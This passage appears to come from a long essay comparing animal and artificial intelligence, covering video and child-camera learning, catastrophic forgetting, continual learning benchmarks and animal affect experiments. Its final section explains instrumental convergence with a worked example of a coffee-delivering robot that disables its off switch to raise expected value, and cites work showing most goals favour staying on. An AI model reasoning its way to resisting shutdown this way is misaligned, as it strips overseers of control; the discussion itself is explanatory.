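Meta's V-JEPA 2, from June 2025, comes closest to repeating the kitten experiment. The network first watched more than a million hours of video, without any control over what it saw. Researchers then trained a second part on under 62 hours of robot recordings, in which each movement command was paired with what the camera saw next. To reach a goal, the system considers possible sequences of movements and chooses the sequence a that minimises

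‖P(s, a) − g‖,

where s represents the current view, P(s, a) is the predicted result of the movements, and g represents a picture of the goal. In two laboratories that did not appear in its training data, robot arms using this method picked up a cup and put it in the right place in 80% of attempts, and a box in 65%. The team had to try several camera positions to find one that worked well.

V-JEPA 2 was roughly like a passive kitten that then spent a short time learning what movements do. It learned this from recordings of robots that people were steering, so it did not make the movements itself. It needed data that connected movements with their results, but someone else's movements were enough. Held and Hein could not have separated the effect of making movements from the effect of having such data, because the walking kitten was the only one whose movements matched its changing view.

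None of this shows that having a body leads to general intelligence. Data from cameras and robots has made models better at describing pictures, predicting physical events and handling objects. But the large gains in mathematics and programming came mainly from text and from reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers.

### What a child sees and hears

Language models need far more words than children do. In 2017 Jill Gilkerson and colleagues estimated that young American children hear about 12,000 words a day from adults, or about 17.5 million in four years. A model trained on ten trillion tokens is trained on about 7.5 trillion words, some 430,000 times as many. Xu and colleagues suggest that richer, interactive experience might reduce the need for so much language.

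In a 2024 paper in *Science*, Wai Keen Vong and colleagues tested how much a network could learn from one child's experience. A boy in Australia had worn a head-mounted camera for a few hours most weeks from the age of 6 months to 25 months. The team paired still frames from 61 hours of the video, about 1% of his waking life, with transcripts of what people were saying at the time. Training made the network's representations of a frame and an utterance more similar if the two had occurred together, and less similar if they had not.

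The network correctly chose which of four pictures matched a word such as "ball" or "crib" 62% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. Scrambling the pairing of frames and utterances before training reduced accuracy to about 27%. With pictures of unfamiliar objects on a white background, the network trained on the correct pairs was right only 35% of the time. It therefore learned some connections between words and things without a body or any built-in knowledge of language. However, the test covered only 22 categories, and the network received written words, whereas a child would have to pick them out of continuous speech.

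The network learned passively, but the child's own actions had already selected and arranged much of what it learned from. A baby who wants a ball, for example, turns towards it, crawls to it and holds it up until it fills his view. The experiment therefore doesn't show that a child could learn the same words by watching passively.

Later recordings suggest that the data are less helpful than they seemed from the 2024 result. Bria Long and colleagues collected 493 hours of video from many children and found that networks improved with more of it but still did worse than networks trained on carefully selected pictures and text. In 2025 Alvin Tan and colleagues reported that the ideal moment for learning a word, when someone names an object the child can see, is fairly rare in such recordings. Children must learn more from these scenes than current networks do, perhaps because of what they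 inherit, because they can act, or because they follow where other people are looking.

Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, argues that children are not really short of data, because so much reaches them through their eyes. He estimates that a four-year-old has been awake for 16,000 hours and that the optic nerves carry about 2 megabytes a second. That comes to

16,000 × 3,600 × 2 megabytes ≈ 115 terabytes,

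which is more than the tens of terabytes in ten trillion tokens of text. He concludes that text alone will not produce human-level intelligence.

The calculation is a poor measure of what a mind needs. One moment of vision is usually almost the same as the next, so most of the 115 terabytes is repetition. V-JEPA 2 was trained on over 60 times as many hours of video as a four-year-old has been awake, but it did not come close to a four-year-old's general abilities. A child born blind receives no visual data but still learns to talk, reason and plan.

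## Lifelong learning and fixed weights

A crow's synapses keep changing throughout its life, but a language model's weights usually stay the same from its release until its developer replaces it. Plasticity is the capacity of a brain or network to keep changing its connections through experience. All the animals usually cited for complex cognition have it, just as they all have neurons, so evidence on whether such cognition requires plasticity has to come from artificial networks.

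### How an animal keeps learning

Synapses can change quickly. In 1973 Tim Bliss and Terje Lømo reported that short bursts of electrical stimulation strengthened synapses in the rabbit hippocampus for hours, an effect called long-term potentiation. Octopuses have it too, in the brain's vertical lobe. In 2008 Tal Shomrat and colleagues found that octopuses remembered a lesson less well the next day if stimulation had already used up the lobe's capacity for strengthening.

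New memories are fragile at first. *Nested Learning* (Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues, 2025) describes two processes that make them last. One stabilises the changed synapses soon after learning, even while the animal is awake. The other happens largely during sleep, when the hippocampus replays recent patterns of activity and helps transfer the memory to the cortex. Replay seems to contribute to memory. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues interrupted the bursts of hippocampal activity that carry replay in sleeping rats, and the rats took longer to learn where food was in a maze.

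Animals also fix part of what they learn, because some connections are easy to change only during a critical period early in life. In the 1960s David Hubel and Torsten Wiesel kept one eye of young kittens closed for several weeks or months. After the eye was reopened, most cells in the visual cortex did not respond to it, whereas closing an adult cat's eye had little effect. Young male zebra finches memorise a song from an adult in roughly their first two months and then sing much the same song for life.

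Some birds also produce new neurons as adults. In 1983 Steven Goldman and Fernando Nottebohm found new neurons in a song-control region of adult canaries, which can change their songs from year to year. But zebra finches, which don't learn new songs as adults, also add neurons to this region, so learning new songs can't be the only reason.

### Forgetting with one weight

When an artificial network learns a second task, it can forget the first. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. In 1989, Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen trained a small network on sums that included the number 1, such as 1 + 3, and then on sums that included the number 2. It soon got the earlier sums wrong.

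A single weight w can show how training on a new task causes a network to forget an old one. Suppose the error is (w − 1)² on task A and (w + 1)² on task B. Training on A moves w to 1. Training on B alone then moves w to −1, which lowers B's error from 4 to 0 but raises A's from 0 to 4, because gradient descent is now reducing only B's error.

One remedy is a penalty for moving w away from 1. If the penalty has strength λ, training on B reduces

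(w + 1)² + λ(w − 1)²,

which is lowest at w = (λ − 1)/(λ + 1). When λ is 1, w settles at 0, with an error of 1 on each task. When λ is 3, w settles at 0.5, with an error of 0.25 on A and 2.25 on B. With one weight, anything that protects the old task gets in the way of the new one.

Extra weights can allow a network to do both tasks well, but training on B can still make it worse at A. Suppose a second weight v affects only task B, whose error becomes (w + v + 1)². Setting w = 1 and v = −2 now solves both tasks perfectly. But if training on B starts from w = 1 and v = 0, gradient descent changes both weights equally and stops at w = 0 and v = −1, so A's error still rises to 1. Mixing examples of A into the training leads to the perfect solution, and so does penalising changes to w but not to v. Elastic weight consolidation, which James Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2017, uses this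 kind of penalty. It estimates how much each weight matters to earlier tasks and penalises changes to the important ones.

### Fast and slow learning systems

People forget too, but usually gradually. In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed that mammals avoid catastrophic forgetting by having two systems that learn at different speeds. In their theory of complementary learning systems, the hippocampus stores each experience quickly, in patterns of activity that overlap very little, so a new memory hardly disturbs the others. The neocortex changes slowly and uses overlapping patterns, which lets it extract what many experiences have in common. Replay mixes recent experiences with older ones, much as mixing in examples of an old task protects that task while a network learns a new one.

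McClelland and colleagues illustrated the problem with an artificial network that had learned some facts about plants and animals. When they then trained it only on facts about penguins, which are birds that swim but can't fly, it lost much of what it had learned about other animals. When they mixed the penguin facts with the old ones, it learned about penguins more slowly but lost little of its earlier learning.

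The best-known evidence comes from Henry Molaison, who lost much of his hippocampus on both sides in an operation for epilepsy in 1953. Afterwards he could form almost no new memories of facts or events, but he kept many from earlier in his life. He improved with practice at tracing shapes seen in a mirror, although he did not remember practising, so the hippocampus is not necessary for learning some skills.

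The neocortex can sometimes learn quickly. In 2007 Dorothy Tse and colleagues trained rats to associate several flavours of food with places in an arena. The rats could then learn new pairs of flavours and places in a single trial, and they still remembered these pairs after the researchers destroyed the hippocampus two days later. New information may therefore reach the neocortex quickly when it fits existing knowledge.

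The theory drew on the failures of artificial networks, and engineers have since borrowed from it. DeepMind's Atari-playing network, published in 2015, stored past moves and trained on random samples of them, and its designers cited replay in the hippocampus as an inspiration. The resemblance between the two kinds of replay, like the one between artificial units and neurons, is therefore partly due to copying.

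### What a released model can still change

A released language model adapts mainly through its context, the text it is currently working on. If a user writes that "blick" means a red cup and asks for a story about a blick, the model can use the word correctly straight away. Attention makes this in-context learning possible without changing the weights, so the definition does not carry over to the next conversation.

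The software around a model can save notes to a file and add them to later contexts, or use retrieval, which searches a collection of documents and inserts the most relevant passages. Either way, the information can affect the model only while it is in the context. A context of a million tokens is long by current standards, but someone who reads and writes 30,000 tokens a day at work would fill it in about 33 days.

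Behrouz and colleagues compare language models to people who, like Henry Molaison, keep old memories but cannot form new ones. The comparison understates how much models can hold in the short term, because a context can contain hundreds of pages, far more than Molaison could keep in mind. But it also makes models seem better at learning than they are, because Molaison got better at mirror drawing with practice, whereas practice does not change a model's fixed weights.

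Developers could keep training a model on its conversations, but they have several reasons not to. *Loss of plasticity in deep continual learning* (Dohare, Hernandez-Garcia and colleagues, 2024) reports that new data usually has too large or too small an effect on a trained network. The usual solution is to train a new network on the old and new data together, which can cost millions of dollars.

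Safety testing also relies on a model staying the same. Many techniques for evaluating AI and keeping it aligned with people's intentions assume a single static model, as Chan pointed out in *In-context learning can mitigate catastrophic forgetting*, a talk at a 2026 machine-learning conference. If the weights changed every day, test results from Monday might not apply to the model by Thursday.

Batching many users' requests also saves energy only because the requests share the same weights, so giving each user a separate full set would lose most of that saving. If all users instead shared one set that kept changing, what the model learned from one user could reach another, a risk Lenton, Arif and Mahmood (2026) raise in *Continual-ARC*.

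### Networks that stop learning

A network that keeps training can also lose the ability to learn anything new. Dohare and colleagues call this "loss of plasticity", and it is separate from forgetting. To measure it, they turned ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, into a long series of tasks. In each task, a network trained on 1,200 pictures and then had to tell two kinds of object apart, such as cats and houses. The tasks were equally hard, so lower accuracy on later ones meant the network was learning less well.

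On early tasks the networks classified up to 88% of new pictures correctly. By the 2,000th task they did little better than a linear network, which has no hidden layers of nonlinear units, and some did worse. In a second experiment, a network learned to recognise 5 kinds of object, then 10, and so on up to 100. At first it did better than a network trained from scratch on the same pictures, but after 40 kinds it began to fall behind, and by the end its accuracy was 5% lower. Forgetting could not explain this result, because the network kept training on the old kinds.

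The failure was more severe in reinforcement learning. A simulated ant got better at walking for about 3 million training steps and then got worse. After 20 million steps it failed every time, although its surroundings had not changed.

Inside the networks, many units had become dormant and others had become too similar to each other. Dohare and colleagues' remedy, continual backpropagation, resets a few of the least useful units to random starting values as training goes on. It measures a unit's usefulness by a running average of

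|h| · Σ |wₖ|,

where h is the unit's output and the wₖ are the weights on its outgoing connections. A reset unit starts with outgoing weights of zero, so it doesn't disturb the rest of the network, and the algorithm leaves it alone until it has had time to learn. In one layer of 512 units, the algorithm reset only about one unit every 200 steps. This prevented most or all of the loss in these experiments.

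Dohare and colleagues conclude that sustained learning needs a random element in addition to gradient descent. In their own experiments, however, a simple penalty on large weights, with nothing random added, kept networks improving over at least 5,000 image tasks, although it worked less well for a simulated ant.

It is also unclear how much loss of plasticity matters for language models, which were too expensive to study systematically. In one of the team's tests the loss was worst in small networks, and the paper notes that it may not occur at all over a small number of tasks. Other researchers have proposed several causes, but none is generally accepted. *Predicting Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2026) cites studies that attribute the loss to dormant units and others that attribute it to changes in the curvature of the error, meaning how sharply the error's slope changes as the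 weights change.

### Attempts to keep models learning

*Self-Adapting Language Models* (Zweiger, Pari and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system in which a language model writes its own training data. The model read a passage, wrote a list of its implications and trained on them. It then answered questions about the passage without seeing it, and reinforcement learning trained it to write lists that led to better answers. Accuracy rose from 33.5% to 47.0%, and the model's own lists worked better than lists by GPT-4.1, a stronger model. But as the model was updated on one passage after another, its accuracy on earlier passages gradually fell.

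Google's *Titans* (2025) includes a small memory network that adjusts its weights as it processes text, changing them more when the text is surprising. In one test, a version of Titans found a number hidden in 16,000 tokens 97.4% of the time, compared with 4.4% for an earlier method that also learned during use. The code was not public, so Di Nepi, Siciliano and Silvestri (2025), in *Titans Revisited*, rebuilt the system from its description. Their version did not always beat established methods, though adding the memory consistently improved on attention alone. They used different tasks, so they did not directly check the 97.4% figure.

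Behrouz and colleagues gave a network called HOPE several layers of memory, in which the parts that change less often keep information longer. They report promising results on learning new languages and new categories, but they ran these tests themselves.

Learning during use is also risky when a model trains on its own answers, because if the answers drift, so does the training signal, and performance can collapse. *Continual Test-Time Learning with Evolution Strategies* (2026) takes the signal from a population of varied models instead of one. It reports less forgetting and accuracy up to 31.7% higher than the original model's, again in the developers' own tests.

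*When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compared eight methods on one small model, Qwen3-8B. One test used Wikipedia facts that had changed from month to month. In another, the model used company reports from successive years to predict whether share prices would rise. Any pattern linking the reports to prices was weak and might not last.

| Method | Changing facts | Weak patterns over several years |
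|---|---|---|
| Rewriting the model's instructions (GEPA) | Learned the most new facts but damaged old ones | Did worse on later years |
| Training on new data while staying close to the previous version (SDFT) | Halved the score on facts that had not changed | Reached about 62% on later years |
| Reinforcement learning (GRPO) | Learned changes without damaging old facts | Lost accuracy |
| Updating weights for each input, then resetting them (In-place TTT) | Little effect | Little effect |

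Keeping old knowledge helps when a pattern persists and hurts when a fact has changed, so no method did best in every test. Narrower problems can be more manageable. In *Predictive maintenance in manufacturing*, Feuerriegel (2026) used five years of data from 25 product configurations at Bosch and found that continual learning methods reduced cost-related measures by more than 40% compared with the alternatives.

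### Notes and weights compared

Asawa, Glaze and colleagues (2026), in *Continual Learning Bench*, tested whether leading models from early 2026 improved with experience. In one task, a model answered 40 questions about a database with obscure table names and scored higher if it needed fewer searches. Halfway through, the testers renamed the tables, so some of what the model had learned became wrong. The test compared each system's score r with its score r₀ when it started every question afresh. Its gain was

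(r − r₀) / (r_max − r₀),

the share of the possible improvement that it achieved. The best average gain over six kinds of task was 25.4%, by Claude Sonnet 4.6 with its whole history in the context. Special memory systems generally did no better. Models often clung to early mistakes despite being told that their answers were wrong. The study did not test any method that changes weights.

Notes can interfere with one another much as weights do. In *Task-Specific Agent Memory For Continual Learning*, Cheng, Du and colleagues (2026) found that an instruction learned from one kind of programming task could hurt performance on another. Keeping separate notes for each kind of task raised average performance from 0.713 to 0.816. *Always-On Agents* (2026) describes a study in which a model repeatedly consolidated its notes. The notes helped at first, but eventually the model did worse with them than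 with no notes.

Lenton and colleagues directly compared learning through notes with learning through weight changes. Models had to work out rules for transforming grids from a few examples. Each rule came back later with a new grid, and every wrong answer or extra example added a penalty. After 200 puzzles, the researchers froze each system and tested it on familiar and unfamiliar rules. The table shows how much lower each system's penalty was than that of the same system with its memory wiped before every puzzle.

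| System | Saving on familiar rules | Saving on new rules |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B with its own notes | Nothing measurable | Nothing measurable |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, a stronger model, told to save a program for each rule | 74% | Nothing measurable |
| Qwen3.5-9B with weights trained to imitate GLM-5.3 Flash | 57% | 29% |

Only weight training helped with new rules, although all the rules used the same basic operations. The comparison is limited because the training relied on a stronger teacher, and the team's attempts to train without one failed. Also, part of what the model learned was how to operate the software around it. Before training, it solved 18 of 100 new puzzles with that software and 31 in a simpler set-up. Afterwards it solved 47 to 52 with the software, more than in either set-up before, so it had also learned something about the puzzles.

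Some of the notes failed because the model did not see them when it needed them. When GLM-5.3 Flash wrote notes without special guidance, the software showed it only six of them, selected before the next puzzle was known. Those six included the right rule on only 40 of 154 occasions.

### Whether context is enough

Researchers disagree about whether in-context learning already serves the same function as plasticity. *When Memories Get Good*, a LessWrong post, argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. *Memory-Centric Continual Learning for AI Agents* (2026) also argues that a system can balance old and new knowledge without constantly updating its weights.

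The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel considers the lack of continual learning a major obstacle to general intelligence. In 2025 he compared this limitation to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and leaving written advice for the next student. According to *Teaching AI to learn*, an article in the AI publication Transformer, OpenAI co-founder Ilya Sutskever agreed with him. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that the problem might be easier than it seemed, and his colleague Sholto Douglas predicted a satisfying solution in 2026. The 2026 tests described above found no general solution, but they could not cover methods that large companies keep private.

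The dispute is partly about what a system needs to learn. A note can easily record the name of a database table, but it is hard to write down how to recognise a promising proof. Lenton and colleagues' results fit this distinction, since notes saved effort on rules the models had already encountered but not on new ones. Defenders of context can reply that pretraining already supplies most general skills, so a deployed model needs to learn only local details, and that larger models may write more useful notes. But even local details proved difficult in Asawa and colleagues' tests.

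*Position* (2026) recommends combining fast learning in context with infrequent weight updates, which resembles the division of labor between the hippocampus and the neocortex. Developers already do something similar, but very slowly, when they release new models trained on newer data.

The difference between lifelong learning and fixed weights mainly affects conclusion (c), that artificial systems will have animal-like capacities. Animals can both solve problems and build up skills over years, whereas a language model can be excellent at solving problems with little ability to build up skills. The objection is much weaker against (a), because models with fixed weights already solve difficult problems, and loss of plasticity has remedies, at least in small networks. Fixed weights may be an obstacle if human-level intelligence includes learning an unfamiliar job over several months, but they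 are a limit of current methods, not of artificial networks in general. The difference does not affect (b) and has no direct bearing on (d).

### One set of weights, many copies

A crow has one brain, and its synapses store what that one crow has learned. A thousand copies of a language model can run at once with the same weights but different contexts. One copy may be helping with a tax return while another writes a play, and neither has access to the other's work. "The individual" could mean the weights, a single running copy, or one user's conversations together with the saved notes, and what the individual has learned depends on which is meant. The weights contain no memory of the tax return, the copy has it only until the conversation ends, and the notes may keep it for years and make it available to a newer model.

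Learning after release would not necessarily make the individual easier to identify. Lenton and colleagues also trained one set of weights on the work of several simulated users, each with different puzzles. The saving on new rules was 29% with one user, 40% with two and 39% with four. Two crows can learn by watching each other, but they can't pool their experience in one set of synapses. If each copy changed its own weights instead, the copies would gradually diverge, as animals with separate lives do.

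## Whether motives and feelings come with intelligence

Intelligent animals want things. Crows guard their food stores, chimpanzees compete for rank and octopuses defend their dens. Some also play. In 1999 Jennifer Mather and Roland Anderson reported that two of eight octopuses repeatedly used jets of water to push a floating bottle around their tank, although this got them no food. If such wants come with intelligence, intelligent artificial systems should have them too, which is conclusion (d).

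Motive, affect and felt experience are separate things. A motive is whatever makes a system pursue one outcome over another. Affect is a positive or negative state, such as fear, that changes how an animal learns and chooses. *Artificial Intelligence and Metazoan Nervous Systems* (Sinmez, van den Hoven and colleagues, 2026) defines affect in much this way, without assuming that the animal feels it. Felt experience is what it is like to be in such a state, if it is like anything. A chess program pursues checkmate without affect, and an animal could in principle have affect without feeling anything.

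### Why animals have motives

One explanation is that animals inherited the chemistry of motivation along with their neurons. Most signals pass from one neuron to particular others, but neuromodulators can also spread through the surrounding fluid and alter the responses of many cells. Sinmez and colleagues describe an experiment in which 30 seconds of flowing water made zebrafish larvae more active for several minutes and more responsive to faint visual movement. When researchers destroyed a group of serotonin neurons, the extra responsiveness disappeared but ordinary vision did not change. Systems of this kind are very old, with at least 30 families of signalling peptides going back to the common ancestor of vertebrates and molluscs.

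However, the same chemical can have different effects in different animals. Serotonin affects feeding in leeches, social dominance in lobsters and fighting in flies, according to *Extrasynaptic exocytosis and its mechanisms*. Its effect can even depend on an animal's rank, as *Serotonin in Animal Cognition and Behavior* describes in crayfish, where it strengthened the response of an escape circuit in dominant animals but had little or no effect in subordinates. *Agitated Honeybees Exhibit Pessimistic Cognitive Biases* (Bateson, Desire and colleagues, 2011) notes that honeybees use octopamine to learn about rewards and dopamine to learn about punishment, whereas dopamine in mammals is best known for its role in reward. Animals therefore share a way of switching the whole brain from one state to another more than they share a fixed set of motives.

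A second explanation is natural selection on bodies that move around and can die. Animals that ignored hunger or injury left fewer offspring, so separate lineages could have evolved similar drives even if their chemistry differed.

According to a third explanation, any flexible learner needs to put a value on outcomes, because it has to choose between many possible actions. In the 1980s computer scientists developed a method for this called temporal-difference learning. The learner estimates the total future reward V(s) to expect from each situation s, and corrects the estimate by the error

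δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s),

where r is the reward it has just received, s′ is the new situation and γ is a number that makes later rewards count for less. Suppose that γ is 1 and that a light always comes shortly before a drop of juice worth 1. At first the juice is unexpected, so it produces an error of 1. With practice the value of the light rises to 1. The light now produces the error of 1, because nothing predicted it, and the juice produces 1 + 0 − 1 = 0. If the juice fails to arrive, the error is −1.

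In 1997 Wolfram Schultz, Peter Dayan and Read Montague showed that dopamine neurons in monkeys behave much like δ, the reward prediction error in temporal-difference learning. The neurons fire when juice is unexpected, later fire at a light that predicts the juice instead, and fall silent when expected juice doesn't come. Engineers had the equation before anyone compared it with these neurons, which suggests that it solves a general problem. But they had drawn on psychologists' theories of animal learning, so the match is not fully independent. The match also has no direct bearing on feeling, since a few lines of code can calculate δ.

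The three explanations can all be partly true of animals, but they lead to different expectations about artificial networks.

| Explanation of animal motives | Prediction for artificial networks |
|---|---|
| Inherited neuromodulator systems | No animal-like motives, unless engineers copy these systems or the motives come from human text |
| Selection on bodies that must survive | Drives such as fear and hunger only if a system's own survival affects which systems persist |
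| Valuation in any flexible learner | Some ranking of outcomes in every capable learner, with the content of the ranking set by its training |

Only the third predicts anything for all intelligent systems, and its prediction is much weaker than conclusion (d). For example, a system could rank outcomes by how well they balance a company's accounts. A released language model normally receives no explicit reward, because developers use rewards only in training. Engineers can imitate some functions of neuromodulators. Sinmez and colleagues cite artificial networks in which a spreading signal reduced forgetting and helped with delayed feedback, but do not take this as evidence that the networks feel anything.

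### Acid, anaesthetic and a striped tank

Octopuses are a useful test of whether lasting negative states exist in animals only distantly related to vertebrates. Many animals have nociception, the detection of harmful stimuli, which can trigger a withdrawal reflex without any lasting bad state. *The Case for Octopus Consciousness* lists further signs that researchers look for before they speak of pain, such as whether an animal later avoids a place and whether it will give something up for relief.

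Crook (2021), in *Behavioral and neurophysiological evidence suggests affective pain experience in octopus*, looked for signs of affective pain in pygmy octopuses. Their tank had a spotted chamber at one end and a striped one at the other, and Crook first recorded which chamber each animal preferred. The next day she injected eight octopuses with dilute acetic acid under the skin of one arm and seven with only salt water, then shut each animal in its preferred chamber for 20 minutes. When they could choose again about five hours later, the octopuses injected with acid avoided that chamber, while those given salt water showed no change in preference.

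In a second experiment, octopuses received an injection of acid and then spent 20 minutes in their preferred chamber. Next, they received lidocaine, a local anaesthetic, and spent time in the chamber they had liked less, which they then came to prefer. Lidocaine had no such effect on octopuses that had never received acid. All the animals injected with acid also groomed the injection site with their beaks and removed a small patch of skin. In separate recordings from the nerves that connect the arms to the brain, the acid caused more than 30 minutes of activity, which lidocaine quickly stopped.

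Jeffrey Mogil, a pain researcher at McGill University who took no part in the work, told a news service of the International Association for the Study of Pain that there was "no way to argue with any of this". But Sinmez and colleagues report an objection from Alexandra Schnell and colleagues that no group received acid and then salt water in place of lidocaine. The octopuses had already been in one chamber with an injured arm, so they may have chosen the other to avoid the first, even if lidocaine brought no relief. And the nerve recordings came from preparations without a central brain, so they can't show what the brain does with the signals.

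The first experiment does not have this weakness. An octopus that avoids a pattern of spots hours after an injury is doing more than withdrawing an arm, and this behavior is good evidence of affect. Its implications for feeling are less clear. The result also bears on why pain evolved. One hypothesis is that lasting pain is useful mainly in social species, where an injured animal can get help. Octopuses are mostly solitary, so their pain seems better explained by the need to protect a soft body, although they may also have inherited some of the mechanisms for pain.

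### Four octopuses on MDMA

The best-known evidence that the chemistry of social behaviour is inherited is much weaker. For *A Conserved Role for Serotonergic Neurotransmission in Mediating Social Behavior in Octopus* (2018), Eric Edsinger and Gül Dölen gave octopuses MDMA (ecstasy), which makes people more sociable by releasing serotonin. Each octopus could enter a chamber with an object or one with a male octopus in a perforated container. After MDMA, the animals spent more time near the other octopus than before. The researchers also found that the part of the serotonin transporter that MDMA binds to is similar in octopuses and humans. They concluded that serotonin's role in social behaviour has persisted through evolution.

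The main experiment used four animals, and Amodio, Fiorito and colleagues (2019) identified serious problems with it in a commentary. No octopus received a placebo between the two trials, so the change might have come from repeated testing. Three of the four had already taken part in an earlier experiment with the same equipment. They might have learned that a caged octopus was no threat, or lost interest on the first day and regained it overnight. Amodio and colleagues also noticed that these three animals' recorded times in each chamber were identical to the second in two supposedly separate trials. When they asked, Edsinger and Dölen confirmed that they had used one set of measurements twice, which the paper did not mention.

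Edsinger and Dölen also reported that the drugged octopuses touched the container with the undersides of their bodies, but octopuses often touch objects this way too. These criticisms don't affect the genetic finding, which makes it plausible that MDMA acts on octopus neurons. However, a drug can bind to the same protein in two species and affect their behavior quite differently.

### Pessimistic bees and birds

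Anxious people tend to expect the worst when a situation is ambiguous. Researchers use judgement-bias tests to look for the same tendency in animals. They teach an animal that one signal means something good and another means something bad or less good. They then give it a pleasant or unpleasant experience and present a signal halfway between the two learned signals.

Bateson and colleagues trained honeybees to extend their mouthparts for an odour paired with sugar and withhold them for a second odour paired with a bitter or weaker solution. They shook 78 of the bees for a minute, to imitate an attack on the hive, and left 69 alone. The shaken bees responded less often to the second odour and to the mixture of the two odours most like it. In other bees, shaking cut the level of dopamine in the blood by about half and serotonin by about two thirds. Bateson and colleagues make no claim about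 what bees feel, but argue that it is inconsistent to accept such results as evidence of anxiety in dogs and reject them in bees. One could also avoid the inconsistency by concluding that the test alone shows less about dogs than people thought.

A bee that doesn't respond may simply be less motivated, or better at telling the odours apart. Procenko, Read and Nityananda (2024), in *Physically stressed bees expect less reward in an active choice judgement*, therefore made bumblebees choose. One colour meant strong sugar solution in a chamber on one side, and another colour meant weaker solution on the other side. Before each test, the team shook 16 bees, trapped 16 under a sponge and left 16 alone. They described the choices with the formula

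P = 1 / (1 + e^(−(B − C)/σ)),

where P is the probability of choosing the high-reward side, C is the colour on a scale from 1 (high reward) to 5 (low reward), σ is the amount of noise, and B is the colour at which the bee is equally likely to go either way. The noise was 0.56 for all groups, but B was 3.38 for undisturbed bees, 2.55 for shaken ones and 2.68 for trapped ones. At the middle colour, 3, this gives probabilities of about 66%, 31% and 36%.

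All the bees made a choice in every test, and in a separate experiment stressed bees drank as eagerly as others, so a lack of appetite is unlikely to explain the result. But the size of the shift is puzzling. Under the model's assumptions, undisturbed bees gave the high reward 3.6 times the weight of the low one, while shaken bees gave the low reward 4.6 times the weight of the high one. If the sugar was worth the same to both groups, shaken bees must have thought a low reward 3.6 × 4.6, or about 17, times as likely as a high one, even though the two were equally common in training. The person who ran the tests and scored the videos also knew which bees had been stressed.

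*Judgement bias may be explained by shifts in stimulus response curves* (Strang and Muth, 2023) suggests a simpler mechanism for optimism in bees. Animals that learn to tell a rewarded colour from an unrewarded one often come to favour colours slightly past the rewarded one, on the side away from the unrewarded one. This effect is called peak shift. Bees given an unexpected drop of sugar visited a colour between the two more often than other bees, but tended to visit a colour on the far side of the rewarded one less often. The sugar seemed to reduce the peak shift, and when the training produced no peak shift, the two groups behaved alike. This explanation may not apply to stressed bees, which Strang and Muth did not test.

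*The exploration of consciousness in insects* replies to sceptics that explaining the results by motivation just replaces one mental state with another. But wanting sugar less is different from being in a generally bad state, and only a bee in the second state would count as having affect in the sense used here.

There is more evidence from birds, but it is mixed. Starlings that had recently lost the enrichment in their cages opened food pots of an ambiguous colour less often than other starlings, whereas a similar comparison of hens in basic and enriched pens found no difference (*Thinking chickens* describes both). Some tests measure only speed, which hunger might also increase. In *The relationship between monoaminergic gene expression, learning, and optimism*, junglefowl chicks learned that white bowls held food and black ones did not, and a chick counted as more optimistic the faster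 it then approached a grey bowl. *Toutouwai display positive judgement bias when tested in the wild* (Shaw and Løvlie, 2025) extended the method to wild New Zealand robins. Among invertebrates, researchers had used it only on honeybees, bumblebees and fruit flies by 2026, according to *Exploring emotional expression in invertebrates*, so there is no comparable result for octopuses.

A computer program could pass any of these tests if a simulated shock lowered its estimate of the chance of reward. So although the tests can provide evidence of affect, they cannot show that an animal feels it.

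### Open-ended learning as a sign of consciousness

In *The Evolution of the Sensitive Soul* (2019), Simona Ginsburg and Eva Jablonka draw a more ambitious link between intelligence and feeling, arguing that one kind of learning, which they call unlimited associative learning, marks the evolution of consciousness. An animal with this ability can learn about a new combination of features, such as a blue triangle with a particular smell, even if no single feature predicts anything. It can also connect events separated by a gap in time, build new associations on old ones, and change how it values something when circumstances change.

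Ginsburg and Jablonka start with features that many researchers think even a minimally conscious being needs. These include combining information from several senses, selective attention, a flexible system of values, and a distinction between self and world. They argue that an animal needs all of these together to learn in an open-ended way, so an animal that does learn this way is probably conscious. They find good evidence of such learning in most vertebrates, some arthropods such as bees, and cephalopods. If they are right, consciousness evolved several times along with open-ended learning.

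Critics question whether the learning requires the whole set of features. Each part of it might work without consciousness, and psychologists disagree about how much people can learn without being aware of it. Artificial systems pose a further difficulty because temporal-difference learning builds new associations on old ones automatically. Once a light has acquired value, a tone that precedes it can acquire value too. A defender could reasonably say that the marker applies only to animals, whose brains achieve such learning in broadly similar ways. But then finding the same learning in a machine would not show that the machine was conscious. An animal that cannot learn in this way might still feel pain, so the marker's absence does not rule out consciousness.

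### Goals without drives

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom stated the orthogonality thesis, that almost any level of intelligence could in principle go with almost any final goal. He uses "intelligence" to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to ends, and a planner with these skills can be given different goals. For example, if a programmer reverses the sign of a chess program's scores, the program will use the same search to find ways to lose instead of ways to win.

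Some moral philosophers object to the orthogonality thesis on the grounds that anyone who fully understood what was good would be moved to pursue it. If so, very high intelligence would rule out some goals, but it still wouldn't supply hunger or a desire for rank. The thesis also concerns only which combinations of intelligence and goals are possible. It implies that a model's intelligence doesn't guarantee familiar goals, but not that models will have strange ones, since training on human text may make some goals far more likely than others.

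A second idea, instrumental convergence, predicts some animal-like behaviour anyway. Steve Omohundro argued in 2008, and Bostrom later, that the same means serve many different final goals. These means include staying in operation, acquiring resources and keeping one's goals unchanged. Suppose a robot's only goal is to deliver coffee, which has a value of 1. There is a 10% chance that someone will switch it off on the way, and disabling the switch would cause a delay that reduces that value by 0.02. The expected value is 0.9 if the robot leaves the switch alone and 0.98 if it disables it. A robot that only maximises expected value will therefore disable the switch, even though it places no value on survival.

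In 2021 Alexander Turner and colleagues proved that, in certain simplified environments, most goals favour keeping more options open. Suppose that being switched off leads to one outcome and staying on leaves three others available. If the value of each outcome is drawn independently from the same distribution, the best of the four is among those three with probability 3/4, so most goals favour staying on. But training doesn't pick goals at random, and the proof applies to ideal planners, which language models may not resemble.

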